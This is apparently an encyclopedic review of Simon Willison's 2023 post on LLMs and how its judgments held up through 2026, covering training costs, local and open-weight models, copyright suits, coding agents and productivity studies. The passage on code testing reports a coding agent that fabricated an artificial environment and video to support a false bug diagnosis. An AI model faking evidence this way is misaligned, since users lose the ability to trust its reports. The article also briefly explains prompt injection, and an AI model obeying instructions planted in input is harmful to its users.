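# Simon Willison's "Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023" and how its judgments held up

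## The 2023 review: its author, its moment and its claims

*Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* is a blog post of about 3,000 words by the programmer Simon Willison, published on 31 December 2023. It reviews a year in which large language models (LLMs), the programs behind tools like ChatGPT, stopped being the speciality of a single company. Willison's main judgments were that LLMs are easy to build, that they run on ordinary laptops and phones, that they write code well, that nobody had yet matched OpenAI's GPT-4, and that what he calls their gullibility was the biggest unsolved problem. He published sequels on the same date in 2024 and 2025 and gave several talks on the subject in 2026, so there are now nearly three years of evidence to test his judgments against.

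### A working programmer's view

Willison is an independent open source developer who has blogged since 2002, according to his *About me* page. He co-created Django, a framework for building websites in the programming language Python. He also made Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line program that sends text to many different models and prints their responses. He was previously an engineering director at the ticketing company Eventbrite. *Simon Willison*, his speaker biography for the Python conference PyCon, lists journalism and software engineering as the two fields he knows best.

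Willison also named prompt injection. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence into French but instead followed an instruction inside the sentence. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form meant only for information such as a name or an address. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) used the term within the week, crediting Goodside with the demonstration and Willison with the name.

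Simon Willison, who wrote the 2023 review, builds software on top of these models and tries out new ones more or less as they appear. The archive page for the month before the review, Willison (2023), *December 2023*, lists seventy posts. Those from the first nine days include notes on a speech translation model from Meta, on Anthropic's advice for questioning its Claude 2.1 model about long documents, and on a set of safety tools, also from Meta, which in his view neglected prompt injection. He is well placed to judge what a skilled user can get out of a released model, but poorly placed to judge what happens inside the laboratories, where he does not work. Nor is he a theorist of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend). When he writes that "we" do not know how to build GPT-4, he is reasoning from the products other companies had put on sale.

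Willison states that he has taken no money from LLM vendors, except when OpenAI paid for his time at a preview of GPT-5, well after the 2023 review. But vendors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often give him early access and free credits, frequently under a non-disclosure agreement.

### The basic terms

An LLM is a program that takes in some text and predicts what comes next. To make one, a developer runs a very large body of text, the training data, through specialised chips called GPUs. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions become good. The weights are all that the finished model keeps of its training, and they fit in a file that can be copied like any other.

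The prompt is the text that a user or programmer gives the finished model. Predicting text is enough for a surprising range of work, because the most likely text after a question is often an answer, and the most likely text after a description of a program is often the program. Prediction also explains hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that have no basis in fact. In a well-known case from 2023, a lawyer cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Willison counts his post about it among his most-read of the year.

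Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, but anyone who wants to do it freely needs the weights, so it matters whether a model is open-weight or closed. Anybody with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models. The owners of closed models, such as GPT-4, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold details of how they trained it. In *2025*, Willison (2025) regretted that none of the Chinese laboratories then leading in open-weight models had released its full training data or training code.

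### The field in December 2023

OpenAI had released GPT-4 nine months earlier, in March 2023, after Microsoft had used it unannounced in its Bing search engine in February, and no competitor had produced anything better. Most people had never tried it. Willison (2024) recalled in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that those who did not pay were mostly limited to models at the GPT-3.5 level, and so formed a very inaccurate idea of what a capable LLM could do. Most models also accepted only 4,096 or 8,192 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is a few thousand words. Claude 2.1 was the exception and accepted 200,000.

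By the end of 2023, Meta had released Llama, in February, and Llama 2, in July, with a licence that allowed commercial use. The French company Mistral had released its first public model in September and had already improved on it twice. Google had announced Gemini Ultra and made large claims for it that outsiders could not yet test. In the last week of the year, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles as training data.

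Expectations were more modest than this activity might suggest. On 1 December Willison posted a quotation from the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard, who thought that pretty much everybody, including the head of OpenAI, agreed that the LLMs of the day were not a path to superintelligence. Howard complained in particular that they failed at fairly simple puzzles that require planning and backtracking, unless the training data contained something similar. Willison's caution about the future in the review he published thirty days later was therefore not unusual.

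### What the review claims

The review makes several kinds of judgment, and it would be unfair to test them all in the same way. Many are findings about what people had already managed to do by the end of 2023. Others identify open problems, which can be checked by looking at whether anyone has solved them since. Two are forecasts, which events can confirm or refute.

Willison begins by saying that LLMs can answer questions, summarise, translate and write code, but can also help students cheat and fill the internet with fake content. He thinks they are "a net positive" so far, because they have made him more productive and entertained him, and he believes that others who learn to use them well will gain too. He acknowledges that some people disagree, including some who "even think they represent an existential threat to humanity". He mentions this fear only once and does not argue for or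 against it, so the post is not evidence either way. He returned to the subject on *Lenny's Podcast* in November 2026, where he said that AI agents lack agency, by which he meant the human habit of thinking about what one wants to change in the world and why. He added what he called a very optimistic view, based on confidence in people and hardly at all on any property of the models, that people inside and outside the laboratories would adapt if matters became frightening.

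After the verdict, Willison reports three findings about access. The first is that a few hundred lines of Python are enough to train a basic LLM, given the right data and the money for GPUs. The second is that thousands of models now run on personal devices, which in January he had expected to take years. The third is that hobbyists cannot afford to train a model from scratch but can fine-tune one, and that the best openly licensed model at any moment is usually a fine-tuned version from the community.

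Willison was surprised that nobody had beaten GPT-4, and he inferred that OpenAI had "some substantial tricks" it had not shared. But he wrote that the situation "may well change in the next few weeks", with Gemini Ultra on its way and Mistral working on a rival.

The next section, "Vibes Based Development", describes an open problem. Programmers had no dependable way to tell whether a model or the wording of a prompt was any good for their task, so they went by feel. The section after it presents a loose finding, that LLMs are both really smart and "really, really dumb". Models kept displaying abilities that their makers had not expected, yet users got better answers from them with absurd tricks such as offering a cash tip. Most of Willison's examples are anecdotes, and he says only "maybe" to one of them, that ChatGPT gives lazier answers in December because it picked up the habit from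 its training data. Earlier that month, though, he had noted a measured case, an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude 2.1 about a single sentence buried in a long document. Starting the model's reply with a short phrase about finding the most relevant sentence raised its score from 27% to 98%.

Willison ranks gullibility above the other open problems. Fifteen months after he named prompt injection, which exploits it, there was still no robust defence, so he thought it might be "quite a while" before agents, AI systems that act on a person's behalf, became useful in practice. He then returns to his findings and suggests that writing code may be the best application of LLMs, since one can run the code and see whether it works. His last subject is ethics, another open problem. Companies had trained almost every major model on other people's work without a licence, and he had heard anecdotes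 of copywriters, artists and translators already losing work to these models. He asks whether this is acceptable but does not answer. The post ends with a few statistics about his blog, including 342 entries tagged "ai" that year.

Willison states most of the findings without qualification. He hedges both forecasts with words like "may" and "I'm beginning to suspect", which makes them harder to refute. He gives neither a firm date, and the closest he comes is "the next few weeks".

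### Reception and sequels

The post drew some notice at the time but little criticism in print. In January 2024 FlowingData, a site about statistics and data visualization, reprinted the passage on how easy LLMs are to build, with a one-line introduction. The warmest published praise came a year later, for the sequel. Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog *Daring Fireball*, quoted Willison's remark that people who understand LLMs have a duty to help everyone else figure them out, and wrote that nobody was doing a better job of it. This praise is a fair measure of Willison's standing as an explainer, but it is not evidence that his judgments were right.

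In *LLMs annual review*, Willison groups his year-end posts into a series and lists their lengths as 2,974 words for 2023, 7,490 for 2024 and 8,273 for 2025. The 2024 review starts with the claim about GPT-4 and reports what had become of it. The 2025 review returns to the doubts about agents, which by then he considered half right.

The texts of 2026 are mostly shorter and lean heavily towards programming:

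- Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, annotates the slides of a lightning talk at PyCon US in May. Its two themes are the improvement of coding agents (programs in which an LLM writes code, runs it and tries again) and the unexpected strength of models that fit on a laptop.
- Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, does the same for a much longer keynote, which he gave in San Jose on 25 September. It goes through the year month by month and checks the predictions he had made in January.
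- Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, a post of 24 November, picks out the moments since November 2025 at which he thinks the models' abilities took a distinct step up.

In February he had also given a talk covering only the previous three months. Willison (2026), in *november-2025-inflection*, took the shrinking span of his surveys, from a year to six months to three, as a sign that the field was accelerating. The spans later grew again, so they are weak evidence of acceleration.

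Willison is judging his own work here, mostly from his daily use. To his credit, he acknowledges its faults. In the 2023 post, he compares training an LLM to building a suspension bridge, which he says hundreds of countries have managed, and then includes a correction that Wikipedia lists 44. In September 2026, he described his January predictions about LLMs as "pretty unambitious". But a programmer who uses coding agents every day is a better witness on code than on what has happened to translators, and outside evidence has to count for more on questions like the second.

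Willison had not published a full review of 2026 by 6 December. The most recent newsletter, Willison (2026), *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, went out on 2 December and covers image design and the podcast interview. The three earlier reviews are all dated 31 December, so a fourth would not be due yet.

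## Building, running and matching the best models

### The price of a training run

Willison thought the most surprising lesson of 2023 was how easy an LLM is to build. He argued that the quantity and quality of the training data matter most. In late 2022, only OpenAI had released a generally useful LLM. By December 2023, he could name eleven other organisations with models better than GPT-3, including Mistral, Baidu and a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

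Willison used Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft Research, as an example of training costs. Microsoft reported training it for 14 days on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 32,256 GPU-hours. Willison estimated that this would cost around $35,000 at the rates of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. That implies just under $1.09 per GPU-hour.

The sum is correct, but it covers only one successful run. It leaves out the researchers' pay, any failed runs and the cost of making the data. For Phi-2, the data is probably the most serious omission. The following year, Willison quoted a report on a later model, Phi-4, in which Microsoft's researchers wrote that the Phi family had always emphasised synthetic data. Synthetic data is training text written by another model, and someone has to pay for that model first.

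The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek v3, a much better model than Phi-2, on Christmas Day 2024. Willison's 2024 review says its training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours and cost an estimated $5,576,000, or $2 an hour. That was about 86 times the computing used for Phi-2 and 159 times the money. The model was still cheap for its quality, since Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours on Llama 3.1 405B, which scored slightly worse on benchmarks. DeepSeek's researchers stated in their paper that the cost figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, so it understates the full cost in the same way as the Phi-2 figure.

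Willison also concluded that training a model from scratch was still beyond a hobbyist's means. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. Training the basic version takes about four hours on eight H100 GPUs and costs roughly $100. By the end of January 2026 Karpathy had cut the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to about $73.

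| Model | GPU-hours | Cost of the final run | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, basic version (2025) | about 32 | about $100 | about $3 |
| Phi-2 (2023) | 32,256 | about $35,000 | about $1.09 |
| DeepSeek v3 (2024) | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | $2.00 |

The claim about hobbyists is therefore no longer true as Willison worded it. It remains true of any model that people would choose for real work, which the $100 version is not. Karpathy compared a conversation with it to talking with a kindergartener.

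Willison could write that LLMs are easy to build and, a few paragraphs later, that "we don't yet know how to build GPT-4" because the word LLM covers both nanochat and GPT-4. The basic training method was public, and a short program could carry it out. But OpenAI had not published what data it used for GPT-4, how much computing power it used or how it refined the model afterwards, and the basic method alone was not enough to reproduce the model.

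### Catching up with GPT-4

By Willison's account, GPT-4's first rival was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. His guess of "the next few weeks" was therefore about right, although he had been watching a different Google model, Gemini Ultra. Anthropic's Claude 3 followed in March. By the end of the year, Willison counted 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

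These numbers are somewhat inflated. OpenAI is itself one of the 18, and the 70 include several versions from the same company. Not every organisation trained its model from scratch, as Princeton's entry was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. The leaderboard also measures which answers people like, and Willison himself calls it a "vibes-based" evaluation. But even a much smaller count would show that other laboratories either rediscovered whatever tricks OpenAI had in 2023 or managed without them within a year. By then, Willison himself attributed the quality of a model almost entirely to careful design of its training data.

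Competition also brought prices down. In December 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens sent to GPT-4. A year later it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model, and $0.15 for the smaller GPT-4o mini, 1/200th of GPT-4's price. Willison gave the example that Google's cheapest model could write short descriptions of all 68,000 photographs in his personal library for $1.68.

He gave more efficient software and hardware as the second cause, and said he had heard on good authority that neither Google nor Amazon was selling its cheap models at a loss. If so, the low prices were not simply a subsidy to win customers. The price of a given level of ability fell, but the best model available was as expensive as ever, since OpenAI had by then made a $200 monthly subscription the only way to use o1 Pro.

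No company has since held a lead like the one OpenAI had in 2023. Willison wrote at the end of 2025 that the rest of the industry had caught up with OpenAI. In November 2026 he described a new top group of models, which he calls "Fable class" after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He said these models can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and supplies the right tools. He put several Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the group and thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon might belong there too.

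### Models on a laptop

A model can run on a personal computer only if its weights fit in the machine's memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes about 54GB. Developers shrink models by quantization, which rounds each weight to a less precise value of four or five bits. Quantization shrinks Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, from 55.6GB to 16.8GB, but the model loses some accuracy.

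In March 2023, Willison's MacBook Pro, bought that year with 64GB of memory, could only just run a model at the level of GPT-3. In December 2024, the same laptop ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered to be in the same class as GPT-4. He had thought a model that good would need a server with at least one GPU costing more than $40,000. Because the hardware stayed the same, the whole improvement came from better models and software.

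Llama 3.3 used so much memory that Willison seldom ran it. A month later Mistral released Mistral Small 3, with 24 billion weights, which seemed to him about as good and used roughly a third of the memory, so he could keep other programs open while it ran. "GPT-4 class" is his own informal label, based on an experienced user's impression of the models on his usual tasks, not on a measurement.

The standard for local models rose during 2025 because Willison had come to rely on coding agents, which may have to call tools hundreds of times in a row while keeping track of a growing amount of text. At the end of that year he had not found a local model he trusted to do this. Couch (2025), in *Local models are not there (yet)*, reached the same conclusion that December after testing laptop models on a simple refactoring task, and hoped for something better in one or two years.

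It took about four months for models running on a laptop to become capable of driving coding agents. Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, credited two new model families, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Earlier failures may not have been due to the models alone. In March, Willison (2026) quoted Georgi Gerganov, whose program llama.cpp first got Meta's Llama working on a MacBook. Gerganov noted that different people had written the many pieces of software between a user's request and the model's answer, and he thought it very likely that something among them was still subtly broken.

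In June, Boykis (2026) reported in *Running local models is good now* that a Gemma 4 model could work as a coding agent with about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the best hosted models. The figure is a personal estimate, but the model ran on a 2022 Mac with an M2 chip and 64GB of memory, much like the laptop on which Willison had found no model good enough. He had expected to need at least 128GB.

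Willison changed his mind in the summer. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes his trial of a 17GB version of Alibaba's newest small model on a 128GB MacBook and on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop machine for AI work. He connected the model on the Spark to a coding agent and asked how logins work in Datasette, his own software, and judged the answer "very solid". The agent then wrote and tested a small program that did exactly what he needed.

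Speed was the main drawback. The model produced 15 to 30 tokens a second, compared with 74 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet. It also reasoned at length before answering. At the default setting, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, Willison's standard test for a new model. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse picture. The model was also much less accurate without reasoning in a later experiment, in which Willison asked it to add numbers of up to 13 digits and give the answer in words. It was right in 24% of 5,070 attempts without reasoning and in 167 of 169 with it.

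Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software business, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that an expensive graphics card for running Qwen models paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis still would not leave the models unsupervised, because they made things up and got stuck in endless loops, most often in heavily quantized versions. Ellis was writing in June, before Qwen 3.8. By November, Microsoft was promoting that newer model for coding agents on developers' own machines (Meswani 2026, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*). The 2025 complaint is therefore out of date for short, supervised tasks on a good laptop, but there is much less evidence that a local model can do long tasks alone.

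### Open-weight models too big for a laptop

Most of the leading open-weight models are too large to run on a typical personal computer. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released in April 2026, is a 1.51TB download, compared with 20.9GB for the Qwen model Willison was running on his laptop that month. Anyone may download GLM-5.1, but few people own the hardware to run it, so most of its users will rent access, much as they would with a closed model.

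These large models are the ones that come close to the closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

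The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell a day further behind every day after that. On release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, so the gap has not narrowed steadily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at about four months, which is in the same range. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

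A benchmark lag can also make a model look better than it is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its fortune. If so, open models' usefulness improved more between 2025 and 2026 than the lag in days suggests.

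The delay is longer for models that fit on a laptop. Willison thought that Qwen 3.8 27B would have been competitive with the best closed models of a year earlier.

### Who makes the best open models

In 2023, Willison found that the community's fine-tuned models were ahead of the companies' own open releases. He saw this as a huge advantage for open models over closed ones, which did not have thousands of volunteers competing to improve them.

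Two years later, the leading open-weight models were all companies' own releases. In the ranking that Willison reproduced in his 2025 review, the top five were GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking, MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.1, each released by the Chinese laboratory that built it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came sixth, and none of the sixteen models in the chart came from a hobbyist. The chart covers only a selection of models, so a fine-tune that nobody had tested could have been better. But the timeline of key open-weight models from 2023 to August 2026 in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also consists of the laboratories' own releases.

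The most likely reason is that the laboratories took over the work volunteers had been doing. In 2023, volunteers could greatly improve a model by training it further on well-chosen examples. During 2025, the laboratories used much of their computing power for a different kind of further training, in which a model attempts huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems and a program checks the answers. Few volunteers can pay for computing on that scale.

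Developers still build on other people's models. In June 2026 a little-known developer called DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0, a family of coding models made from Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. DeepReinforce claimed the best results of any open model of similar size, and Willison tried one of the models and found that it handled an agent's tools well. This is the kind of success he had in mind in 2023, although it came from an organised laboratory and in a smaller class of model. By the end of 2025, his judgment no longer described who led the field.

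### Unlicensed training data

Few of these developers disclose what text they trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some developers do disclose it, including the research institute Ai2, whose OLMo models Lambert lists among those released with their data and code as well as their weights.

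When Willison questioned unlicensed training in 2023, he was particularly concerned that the models would compete with the people whose work had gone into them. He has kept looking for what he calls "vegan" models, which are trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. The most ambitious he has described is talkie, which three researchers released in April 2026 after training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Only the basic version qualifies, because the researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to judge answers and generate practice conversations when they turned it into a chatbot.

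American courts have approached the question through fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on how much the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. Two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown evidence that their sales were harmed. He thought other authors might succeed by showing that machine-written books dilute the market for human ones. Neither decision binds the New York judge hearing the *New York Times* case.

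In March 2025 that judge, Sidney Stein, let the newspaper's main claims against OpenAI and Microsoft go ahead but dismissed some lesser ones (Bloomberg Government, *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit*, 2025). In August 2026 he refused to let the newspapers accuse Microsoft of deeper involvement in the training (Whitford, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, 2026). On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked him to decide central questions without a trial.

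According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions of articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that ChatGPT seldom reproduces articles for users, but it does not address the complaint that OpenAI copied them in the first place. Nor does it address Willison's worry about competition, since a chatbot can replace a newspaper for some readers without copying its sentences.

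The US government has sided with the companies, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI had cited 20 supporting briefs, including the government's, and that several of them attack the idea of market dilution.

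In 2023, Willison expected the case to be hard to decide. When Rijo wrote, nearly three years after the *Times* sued, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, and the last written replies were not due until 6 November.

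## Writing code and judging models

In 2023 Willison gave two reasons why writing code may be the best application of LLMs. Programming languages such as Python and JavaScript have far simpler grammar than Chinese, Spanish or English, and running code tends to reveal anything the model made up.

The simple grammar of programming languages explains why models seldom write Python that fails to parse, but not why their programs would do what the user wanted, since most bugs are in grammatical code. Models also wrote fluent English already, so grammar wasn't what limited them there. The argument that models are especially suited to writing code therefore depends mostly on the fact that code can be run.

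### Why it matters that code runs

An LLM's invented functions are easier to catch than its invented court cases, because the program stops with an error message that usually names the function. A paragraph that cites an invented case looks like any other, so someone has to look the case up to catch the error.

ChatGPT Code Interpreter, a feature that Willison first used in early 2023, makes use of this difference. When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a short Python program, and ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the program can do little damage. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and writes a corrected version, repeating this until the program works. Willison wished for an equivalent that could check facts in ordinary prose.

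Error messages reveal crashes, but a program can also run without errors and give the wrong answer, for instance by averaging the wrong column of a spreadsheet. To catch that, someone has to supply a test, and a model that writes its own test may write a worthless one. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several impossible answers, the agent named a plausible change and made a video showing the feature working before it and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. Luu still uses agents heavily, and rates a process with extensive automated testing and no human review above any that relies on reviewers.

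Automatic checks on code are also useful for training models, a use Willison did not mention in 2023. In 2025 the AI laboratories relied heavily on such checks in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which adjusts a model's weights to make attempts like its successful ones more likely, without anyone having to grade the answers. Willison's 2025 review quotes Karpathy's explanation that models trained this way learn to break a problem into steps and to go back when a step fails. Karpathy attributed most of that year's progress to this training.

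In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) wrote that programming problems suit this method because they have built-in conditions for success. His 2023 argument had identified the right property of code but not that property's most important use.

### From small tools to coding agents

In June 2024 Anthropic introduced Claude Artifacts, which lets Claude write a small web application and run it inside the chat window. Willison made 14 little tools this way in one week that October. By the end of the year several other companies had built something similar, and he called the feature a commodity.

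Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, goes through the same cycle as Code Interpreter, but on a programmer's existing files and across a whole project. Anthropic announced it as the second item in a post about a new model, but by 2 December the company was reporting $1 billion in run-rate revenue from it, meaning a year's income at the current pace. That much revenue shows that programmers wanted the tool, but it doesn't measure how good its code was.

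Willison dates the change in quality to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. He wrote that coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". A year later, he recalled that he had not relied on Claude Code before then because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster. The change may have been less sudden than he remembers, because he wrote in his 2025 review that he had been using the web version of Claude Code almost daily since October. But by January 2026 he was writing less than a tenth of his code by hand, and he said the same was true of many expert programmers he knew.

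Some of the agents' projects weren't worth keeping. Over the holidays Willison had an agent write a JavaScript interpreter in Python, which he later described as buggy, slow, insecure and of no use to anyone. He has quietly retired quite a few other projects from the same weeks.

His November 2026 account makes much stronger claims. He used Claude Fable 5.2 to put out three releases of Datasette and five of LLM in three weeks, and he wrote that the model can build any software a user can imagine and clearly describe. He does not expect to go back to typing most of his code himself.

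In September, Willison reassured an audience that designing a fun game was still a human skill. He then told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his own strategy game "a LOT more fun", and after the model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, he found the game deeply entertaining. No program can verify that a game is fun, so if he is right, the models have improved at more than the problems used to train them. However, the only evidence in this example is his opinion of his own game.

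Willison has also become more critical of the code LLMs wrote in 2023. In January 2026 he wrote that saying LLMs write garbage code was "entirely correct" that year and remained true for most of 2024. The 2023 review had called their code "surprisingly competent" and their effectiveness astonishing. Code could have been the best application of LLMs while still being poor by professional standards, so the review's main claim survives, but its praise is harder to reconcile with his later view. He probably judged the code in 2023 by whether a short program worked at all, and in 2026 by whether he would put it in a serious project. The 2023 text is better evidence of what he thought at the time.

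### How much faster programmers work

Early experiments found that AI tools helped programmers. In a trial described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as one types. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, but the task was small and standard, and it probably resembled a lot of training data.

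The research organisation METR tried to measure real work instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. They then divided the average time with AI by the average time without it, after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks.

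The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38%. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor, the main tool in the trial, before, and they knew their own code unusually well, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers. The gap between what people believed and what happened is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason for caution about every personal report of a speedup, including Willison's.

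In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

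Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing people and tasks. Its estimate was a speedup of about 20%, even with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

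Other methods give much larger estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who reported a median speedup of three times but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The speedup can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project does not need. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR (2026) also used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate time savings by a factor of 1.5 to 13, which the analyst regards as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

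The models have continued to improve since. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Everyone in this pilot used AI, so it measures the difference between the two models, not the total benefit of using one.

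A programmer who writes code faster does not necessarily finish more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, with more comments and more code sent back for revision.

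These figures are stronger evidence for Willison's claim that LLMs are good at writing code than for any claim about how much useful software results. They also cover only about four months of work after the November 2025 models. Firms may since have found ways to review code faster, perhaps with the heavy testing that Luu recommends.

### Judging models by feel

Willison's 2023 complaint about "Vibes Based Development" came from his own work. He would put some words of a prompt in capitals to insist on a particular format, but he had no way to tell whether this helped. He needed a few weeks of work with a model to learn its strengths and weaknesses. He hoped programmers would move beyond vibes in 2024.

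His phrase is easy to confuse with "vibe coding", which Karpathy coined in February 2025 for having an LLM write software and not reading the code. Willison's complaint was about choosing a model or prompt by feel, which a programmer can do while still checking every line the model writes.

Evals, which are automated tests of how well a model or prompt does a given task, already offered a remedy. A programmer collects example inputs, decides what counts as a good answer to each, runs both versions of the prompt on all of them and compares the scores. In his 2024 review, Willison called writing evals the skill most needed to build useful applications on LLMs. He quoted Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who advised writing the tests first and then looking for a prompt that passes them. But he was still working out how to write evals for his own projects and had found little good guidance.

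Willison's best-known test, which is hardly an eval, asks a model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes an image as text. He has used it since October 2024. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle, so he expected the training data to contain nothing similar. During 2025 he noticed that better models tended to draw better pelicans, which he could not explain. The pattern broke down in the spring of 2026, when a Qwen model on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. He concluded that the test had reached its limits, and by September he was calling it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark", but he still uses it.

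Conformance suites have been more useful. These are existing sets of tests that any correct version of a program, such as a web page parser, must pass. At the end of 2025 Willison found that agents were remarkably effective when they had such a suite to work against. He used one to move an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript, and another for the JavaScript interpreter that he later disparaged. That second project showed that passing a suite can establish that a program behaves as specified, but not that it is fast, secure or worth writing. Most software also has no such suite.

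Willison still compares models largely by impression. In May 2026 he remarked that the "best" model had changed five times the previous November, "depending mostly on vibes". His "Fable class" has no test for membership, and he praises Fable 5.2 for taste that almost exactly matches his own. He does sometimes measure, as when he ran thousands of additions on a local Qwen model, and his software releases are public. But METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

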